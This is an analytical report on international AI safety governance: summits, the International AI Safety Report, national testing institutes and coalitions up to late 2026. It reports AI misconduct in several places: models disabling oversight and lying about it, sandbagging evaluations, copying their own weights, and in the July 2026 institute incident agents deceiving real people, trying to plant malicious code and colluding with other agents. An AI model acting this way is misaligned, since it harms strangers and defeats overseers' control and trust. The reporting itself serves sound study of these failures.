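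Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported that Britain at first gave no reason for refusing. A government spokesperson later said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. This was nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint, since he objected to international caution about AI, while the British government wanted a more substantial treatment of the dangers.

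The two refusals removed little protection because the statement contained so little. They were a political loss, though, because fifteen months after Bletchley the United States, which had the most advanced AI industry, would no longer sign even a general text about safe and inclusive AI.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was far larger than the earlier meetings, with hundreds of thousands of participants, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). The organisers released the declaration a day late, while India's technology minister was still seeking more endorsements.

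Sources differ on how many countries and organisations backed the New Delhi Declaration. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) gives 88, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia.

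The declaration has seven themes, among them economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. The passage closest to these subjects, on "secure and trusted AI", takes up about 100 of the declaration's nearly 900 words. In it, governments recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, and a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks. They do not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

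American support was a surprise. Kratsios, who had opposed international control of AI at the Security Council, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and Common Dreams (2026) inferred that the United States would not endorse the text. But the text contained little for the United States to object to. The drafters described nearly every initiative as voluntary, twice mentioned respect for national sovereignty or national laws, and left out the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which the Paris signatories had backed.

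In New Delhi, companies voluntarily committed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, which could help governments track the effect on jobs, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Better testing could contribute to safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. Neither commitment limits what a company may build. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Nolan, thought it a good sign that companies had made any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

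The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), it will give equal place to spreading AI's benefits and to "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is helping to shape the programme. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* reports that the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028.

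### The International AI Safety Report

The expert report commissioned at Bletchley came to focus more on catastrophic risk, even as the summit declarations moved away from it. The first full edition, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. For the February 2026 edition, Yoshua Bengio and the writers dropped those subjects and concentrated on risks from the most capable systems. They left the wider social effects to others, including the UN panel that Bengio now co-chairs.

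A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Specialists comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate the panel's members. The writers consider all the comments but decide for themselves what to change, and Bengio has final responsibility.

Governments therefore have no veto over the AI report. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That is slow, but governments will find it harder to dismiss sentences they have approved. The AI report can be quicker and blunter, but governments can dismiss it more easily. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and then declined to endorse it. China nominated a member of the advisory panel.

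The report contains no policy recommendations. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues conclude that the likelihood is uncertain and the possible severity extreme. Some of the experts they cite consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The writers identify three conditions for a disaster of this kind:

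- AI systems can undermine human control, for example by deceiving their overseers, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown.
- They tend to use those abilities harmfully, because somebody tells them to or because training has given them goals that nobody intended.
- People deploy them where they can do damage, with access to money, computers or vital infrastructure.

Researchers had found early signs of the first two conditions in laboratories. When they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of their actions. Other models deliberately scored badly on tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. In one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to a new server.

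Training can produce unintended goals even when nobody is malicious. In one experiment, people rated a model's answers, and the model became better at persuading them that it was right without being right more often. In another, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, because they failed at long tasks and could not reliably combine the necessary skills. Their evidence stops at December 2025, before the hacking of Hugging Face and the UN panel's September warning, so this judgement applies to the models of 2025 and is a poor guide to later ones.

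The report found that safeguards had improved but still had significant limitations. It had become harder to get harmful answers from models, but users could still sometimes do so by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the model, and other people can remove its safeguards. Tests before release had also become less reliable because models were better at recognising them.

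The main proposed remedy is to combine several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. In a hypothetical case where each of three safeguards misses one attack in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three if their failures are independent. If whatever defeats one also defeats the others, one in ten still gets through. An AI system that can detect when it is being monitored could defeat several safeguards for the same reason, so combining them offers less protection against a deceptive AI than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

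### The dispute over the agenda

Many people who supported the first summit think the later ones abandoned its purpose. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called Paris a "missed opportunity", and Russell thought it had turned from risk to commercial opportunities. An opinion article in The Straits Times put most of the blame on American pressure, which it said had pushed talk of safety into side meetings. After New Delhi, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed dangers such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

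The case for the wider agenda starts with AI's uneven spread across countries. Most of the computing power is in the United States and China. More than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with under a tenth in many poorer countries. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presents India's summit as a deliberate attempt to add growth, social inclusion and practical uses to the agenda. In a foreword to the safety report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw argued that for poorer countries, safety itself depends on inclusion and capable institutions.

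The complaint about who sets the summits' priorities is reasonable. Only 28 of the UN's 193 members signed the Bletchley declaration, and the ten countries behind the leaders' declaration in Seoul were all rich. But it is an exaggeration to call the summits a club interested only in safety. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended Bletchley, and the declaration there supported help for developing countries and efforts to close the digital divide.

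A single summit can discuss both access to AI and the danger of losing control of it, as the Swiss evidently hope to do. Poorer countries also have a strong interest in the second subject, because they would suffer from a catastrophe they had no part in causing. The critics' strongest argument concerns the thresholds. Ministers had set themselves a specific task with a deadline, and they could have widened the agenda without dropping it. Development was also being discussed elsewhere, including in several UN bodies, whereas there were few places where American and Chinese officials could discuss frontier risks with the companies creating them.

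Some of that discussion has moved outside the summit series. In mid-2026 the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China, invited the heads of frontier AI companies to its leaders' meeting at Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 also came from a separate event.

### The summits and the five tests

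The summits began with a scope close to what Bostrom wanted and then moved away from it. Governments acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm at Bletchley and of AI escaping human oversight in Seoul, but they said almost nothing about either in Paris and nothing in New Delhi. The safety report still covers both risks.

The summits have no system for sharing costs. Each host pays for its own summit, and the sums are small. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the expected cost of the main event in Geneva at about 6 million francs. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research centre in Quebec, provide the safety report's secretariat. One willing country can easily supply a meeting or a report for everyone, so free riding does little harm here. Making AI safer is more expensive, since it may mean delaying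 or giving up a valuable model, and no summit has arranged for anyone to share that cost.

The summits have probably reduced the risk slightly. The best evidence is the extra safeguards that companies introduced in 2025, though some of those companies would have acted without a summit. The safety report gives every government the same summary of the evidence, which is valuable if they use it. The thresholds might have done more, because they would have given companies a common standard instead of leaving each to choose its own.

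The summits have been more inclusive than most arms control. Seoul brought in companies as well as states, and the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, which gave a general warning, and the New Delhi declaration in 2026, which gave none. But participation has varied with what signatories were asked to accept, and China did not sign the ministers' plan for thresholds. Seventeen Chinese companies, most of which are not on the Seoul list, made separate safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024, Bengio and colleagues report.

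The summits provide no way to verify or enforce companies' promises. Companies write their own thresholds, test their own models and decide whether they have complied, and the only penalty for breaking a promise is bad publicity. Legislators have begun to fill this gap with the EU's AI Act and a Californian law, which now require some developers to disclose information about severe risks. The EU's code of practice builds on the same kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul. These laws can bind a developer that does business in Europe or California, but they give no government the power to inspect a laboratory in another country.

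## National AI safety institutes and their network

After the Seoul summit, companies still judged their own models against thresholds they had written. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks, provide some outside scrutiny. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. They have permanent technical staff, which the summits lack, and they can often examine a model before its release.

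### How an institute tests a model

Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary customer, but an institute learns more if the developer provides the model before release and switches off some safeguards. Testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every dangerous request.

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the institute's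 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in renegotiated form.

Testers then measure what the model can do. For cyberattacks, they use simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", contains about 20 machines and requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers also check whether the model's safeguards work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in London trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make an anthrax weapon. They asked in several ways, and when it refused, they used their own algorithm.

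Some tests look for signs that a model might work against its users. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case.

The institute reports weaknesses to the developer, which can fix them before release, and briefs other parts of government. It publishes some of its findings and withholds others, such as details that would help an attacker. In May 2026 the British institute published test results on the length of cyber task that frontier models can reliably finish. That length had been doubling every five months since late 2024, roughly a fivefold increase each year. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the newest models were well above the trend (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

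In Britain and the United States, the institutes need a company's consent for every step that involves it. A developer can refuse access, or release a model despite a bad result. The EU is the main exception among the institutes' partners, because its AI Act allows the European Commission, which includes the EU's AI Office, to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and to fine a provider that refuses.

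### The British and US institutes compared

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025), then Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (autumn 2026) |
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million a year from a temporary loan |
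| Staff | More than three times the US number | Under a third of the British number |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director who also runs NIST |
| Power to demand a model or stop its release | None | None |

The figure for Britain's budget comes from its AI Security Institute. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November 2026, put the US institute's budget at about an eighth of Britain's. Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost a sixth, mostly because it includes a loan in the US budget. By either estimate, the US, which has most of the leading AI developers, spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

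Britain renamed its institute a few days after refusing to sign the Paris summit statement. Ministers wanted it to focus more on national security and crime, and set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, according to the government's statement to Parliament. The institute continued to study loss of control, so its priorities changed less than the new name might suggest.

The US made more substantial changes. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming, he made the institute "industry's primary point of contact" in government, as NIST (2025) put it in a staff presentation. The second renaming followed a September 2026 order from President Trump telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the results.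 Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far beyond any human's, whereas the order applies it to all AI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Staff with those instructions can share test methods with other countries, but they are badly placed to negotiate common limits.

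In April 2026 the White House removed the US institute's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. On 2 June Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of AI's cyber abilities. Republican Senator Ted Budd then wrote to the White House about reports that the institute had to stop publishing its evaluations, and asked officials to let it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

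The halt was only partial, as NIST has since published assessments of several Chinese models, guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing, and a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. Separate public reports on new American models, which are the most capable, seem to have stopped. The government finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

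In the autumn, officials asked the institute's staff to report informally to the White House. The administration also planned to move three senior officials there, according to The Information, as relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or suppress the institute's findings to please the industry. Others expected the institute to gain influence and perhaps money. It had little influence before. Transformer reports that the institute had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration imposed export controls on them, yet its results made little difference to the decision.

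The British institute has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on their mid-2026 models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American one with none. However, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. Its access depends on good relations with the companies that new laws would bind. In October the British government announced AI security measures that included planned changes to legislation (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

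American legislators have also proposed a bill that would establish the institute in law, making it harder for a future president to abolish, and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million and put the institute in charge of licensing independent auditors. Neither had passed when Transformer described them in July.

### The other members, and China

The international network of institutes began with ten members: Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The EU's member is a regulator, Singapore's institute grew out of a university research centre, and Kenya joined without a dedicated institute.

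China is not a member of the network and has no single government institute that does the same job. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It mainly represents Chinese experts in international discussions. Unlike Britain and the United States, China legally requires developers of public chatbots to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before release. Those checks have mostly concerned prohibited content, such as political criticism, and offer little protection against a model that could help build a weapon.

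Chinese authorities are also extending their national emergency system to advanced AI. The system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that concrete mechanisms for the first two were still under development. It proposes borrowing from Western companies' safety frameworks, including their tests for dangerous capabilities. If China did so, its testers and those in the network would test for many of the same dangerous capabilities.

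### From San Francisco to a new name

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

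The network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, no longer includes the word "safety", and neither do the names of its two best-known members. The new name fairly describes the work, which covers how to measure AI systems but not what anyone should do with the results. In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices and unsettled questions, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* introduces. They met again in Seoul and in July issued guidance on automated tests, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Paris Declaration of November 2026 also supports the network's efforts to make results comparable.

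### What the joint tests found

Two institutes can give the same model different scores because they phrase questions differently, allow it different amounts of time or mark its answers by different standards. If their results are not comparable, a government cannot rely on another country's tests and has to repeat them. The network has run three joint exercises to find out where such differences come from.

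The network's first testing exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone could download. NIST explains that members ran the tests on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and documented each step so that they could trace differences in the results to differences in method. The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models followed safety rules in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The network's main lesson from these exercises was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

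The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes two separate sets of tests. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in about 1,500 tasks where they might leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Participants translated the English tasks and tools into eight other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who spoke each language checked those judgments.

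In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of tasks, and the rate was slightly lower in most other languages. The best rate in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. In the earlier exercise, which used conversations, rates had reached about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and subjects, so their rates are only roughly comparable, but the drop suggests that a model can refuse a harmful question and still carry out a harmful task.

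The choice of judge also mattered a great deal. One software judge disagreed with the human markers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and for most languages they were too lenient. In the extreme case where every error by the second judge was a failure marked as a pass, a model that people would pass 35 per cent of the time would score 63 per cent. Two careful institutes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour just because one used people and the other used software.

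Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests. They all started with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit on how much text the model could process, then each changed some of them. Making the answers more random lowered one model's accuracy but hardly changed the other's. Doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test computers were a bigger problem, and the models had run into them on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the scores may have understated what the models could do.

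The United States led the first exercise with Britain and Singapore but is not listed as a participant in the other two. Instead, it has worked directly with Britain. In July 2026 the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days after its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two best American models did so six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

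With so few attempts, one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average number of steps is more informative because it uses what happened in all ten attempts.

### The test that attacked real people

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent had been trying to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent had invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

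The institute had tasked seven models with breaking into a cyber range, in 122 runs. In ten of these, an agent took action against real people or organisations, and investigators counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The investigators found no evidence of real-world harm.

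Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Their only instruction was to solve a difficult exercise, and in some runs a setup mistake led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. One also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

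The model may have thought that the people it targeted were part of the exercise. In an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, although when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

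Ordinary customers could not have run this test, because the institute had switched off filters that block dangerous cyber activity in the public versions. This deeper access revealed a form of deception that had until recently been largely theoretical, but it also put strangers at risk without their consent. The agents had open internet access, and general security monitoring took three days to detect their activity. The institute stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but admitted that it had not reconsidered the agents' internet access quickly enough as models improved. It has since promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and better checks that each task is solvable.

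Publishing all this embarrassed the institute but helped everyone else who tests AI. A company in the same position would have had stronger reasons to keep quiet, though OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents that summer.

### A public good with no power behind it

The case for the institutes is that they produce something every country can use. Britain gives Inspect away, so a government with a small budget can run the same tests on any model it can obtain. In Barrett's terms, this is a single best effort, because £66 million a year from one state can improve testing worldwide and it matters little if others free ride. Countries also shared the work of the joint exercises fairly, since each contributed the languages its people spoke. The network comes closer than the summits to Bostrom's ideal of cost-sharing.

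Early access to models is harder to share than software. Kenya can run Britain's software, but it cannot examine an unreleased American model unless the developer agrees. Most countries have to rely on what Britain and the United States publish, and the United States chose to publish less in 2026.

The British institute studies loss of control, and the American one has been told to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. Both work on dangers that could lead to an existential catastrophe, though neither is devoted to existential risk. The network's exercises have mostly dealt with lesser harms such as fraud, which are easier to test safely and among members that do not share secrets with each other.

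It is hard to say how much the institutes reduce the risk. Developers have fixed weaknesses that testers found, but a test can show that a model is dangerous without being able to show that it is safe, especially if the model recognises that it is being tested. Government testing could also give false reassurance if a company can advertise it and release the model whatever the result. The institutes would have to do much more than find individual flaws to approach the optimal amount of protection, and the abilities they measure are growing much faster than their budgets.

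More developers take part than critics of voluntary agreements might expect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all cooperate with the US institute. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that testers can, to some extent, evaluate a model from an unwilling or foreign developer, but only after its release. Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights within days of the assessment, and the two institutes had no power to delay publication. Published weights also let users bypass a model's safeguards, as NIST (2026) noted of another Chinese model.

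The institutes do best on the verification half of the fifth test. They employ people outside the companies who can check some of the companies' claims, and AI has little other outside verification. Enforcement is missing, even though governments have some power to enforce. The United States used export controls to block Anthropic's models, then restored access after the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff intervened. The government had experts who could advise on when to use its power to stop a release, but it made the decision largely without them.

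## Coalitions that include only some of the leading AI powers

Most governments cannot stop a dangerous model before its release, because its developer is in the United States or China. Since 2024, several groups of states have tried to gain some influence over AI without waiting for every leading power to join. The table lists the five main arrangements and their known members as of November 2026.

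| Arrangement | Members | Legal force | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | European and other states, including the US as a signatory | Binds countries that ratify, once five have done so | China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states, including China | Treaty | United States |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission | None | US, China, Britain, France, Japan, India |
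| Paris Declaration | Nine states and at least nine companies | None | US, China, Google, Meta |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Understanding between leaders | Everyone else |

### A treaty on human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, as did Britain, Israel, Norway and the EU. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations.

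Countries that ratify the convention are legally required to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people harmed by an AI system a way to challenge it. They must also identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, require testing before first use where appropriate, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These duties would suit a framework against existential risk quite well, but the exemptions exclude much of what such a framework would need to cover.

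National defence is outside the convention, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The British institute's test of July 2026, in which AI agents deceived real people, might well have met that condition. A developer that trained an equally dangerous model and kept it securely contained would probably have no duties under the convention until it released the model. Each member can either apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", which gives it wide discretion over the companies that build nearly all frontier AI.

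The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory ratified it in its first year. Even in force, it would have no inspectors, and the countries that joined would report to a conference of the parties. American ratification looks very unlikely while the White House rejects international control of AI.

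### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. António Guterres attended the ceremony.

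According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), WAICO's purposes are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". The Chinese foreign ministry has emphasised closing the gap in access between rich and poor countries. Apart from the word "safe", these stated purposes don't address catastrophic risk, and they include no limits on what members may build and no plan for a loss of control.

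An organisation devoted to access could still become useful for safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency both inspects countries and helps them use nuclear technology, and that help gave many states a reason to accept inspections. WAICO has so far announced only assistance, not inspections, but if China ever wanted its partners to accept outside testing, access to Chinese models would be a strong inducement.

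WAICO's members have a modest share of the world's capacity to build frontier AI. By the UN panel's figures, they have between 15 and 25 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, most of it in China.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The text closest to the 2002 framework, the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came from two small countries with no leading AI developer. It was published on 21 September with 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Press reports gave 21 or 22 countries. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

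The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
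3. UN members should use the mechanisms they already have and "explore" a new international institution. It would write standards, make verification possible and call states together once AI passes certain capability thresholds.

It is odd that the signatories address the first request to others, because they run governments themselves. A company can promise to test its models, but only a government can make testing mandatory. Most of the signatories could pass such a law for their own markets without waiting for anyone else.

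The third request includes verification, which most political declarations on AI leave out. It also revives the capability thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul and then dropped. Asteroid agencies had chosen their warning threshold in advance, so when 2024 YR4 passed a 1 per cent chance of impact, nobody had to argue about whether to issue a warning. AI has no comparable number yet, and the leaders did not suggest one. They also set no deadline and asked only to "explore". The institution they describe could call states to a meeting but could not stop a training run.

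*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absentees. Some of these countries had fewer objections than others. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI, and within two months Britain, France and Japan had signed a text that approvingly cited the Finnish and Norwegian call.

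### From Évian to the Paris Declaration

That text was the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which President Macron organised on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. It shares only a city and a host with the Paris summit statement of February 2025. Its signatories present it as a continuation of earlier efforts, including the G7's meeting with AI companies at Évian, the Seoul commitments, and the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023.

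The G7 would be a natural core for a Western coalition, since it includes the United States and the home countries of most leading developers outside China. But of its seven members, only Canada, France, Japan and Britain had signed by 10 November. Italy, the United States and Germany had not, although Germany had signed the September call.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The Canadian page lists ten companies, and the Dutch page lists nine, omitting Sakana AI of Japan. In the Canadian version, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The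 Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to these areas.

The signatories committed to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and building a public collection of those findings. The framework would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, which had disappeared from the AI summit declarations after Seoul.

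Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. This goes further than the Council of Europe's treaty, which exempts most research. But the promise covers only operations within a developer's control, so it cannot apply to copies that other people run after a company has published a model's weights. Governments recognised that laws should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

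Under the third commitment, governments, researchers and companies would share information and warn each other early about serious incidents. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The drafters were more cautious about how to organize all this. They saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", so a government could decide against a mechanism without breaking the commitment.

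CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The criticism is fair. The signatories set no shared limit on risk, so each company can keep using thresholds it wrote itself, and independent evaluation depends on what is "appropriate" and on existing arrangements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta and xAI did not, nor did any Chinese developer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting but did not sign.

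Still, if a company has publicly promised to be able to shut down a model during training, its staff and any whistleblower have a public commitment to hold it to. Governments could also write the paragraphs on liability and whistleblowing into national law, which would give them more force than a declaration does.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have not joined the Finnish and Norwegian call or the Paris Declaration, but they have begun talking to each other about AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former officials who argued that such talks would give Washington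 valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and China presumably expects the same in return.

On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. The omission made agreement easier but set aside the AI policy the two sides have quarrelled over most. The discussion took place alongside trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid, in-depth and constructive.

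Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence". The ministry's English text instead uses "AI" throughout.

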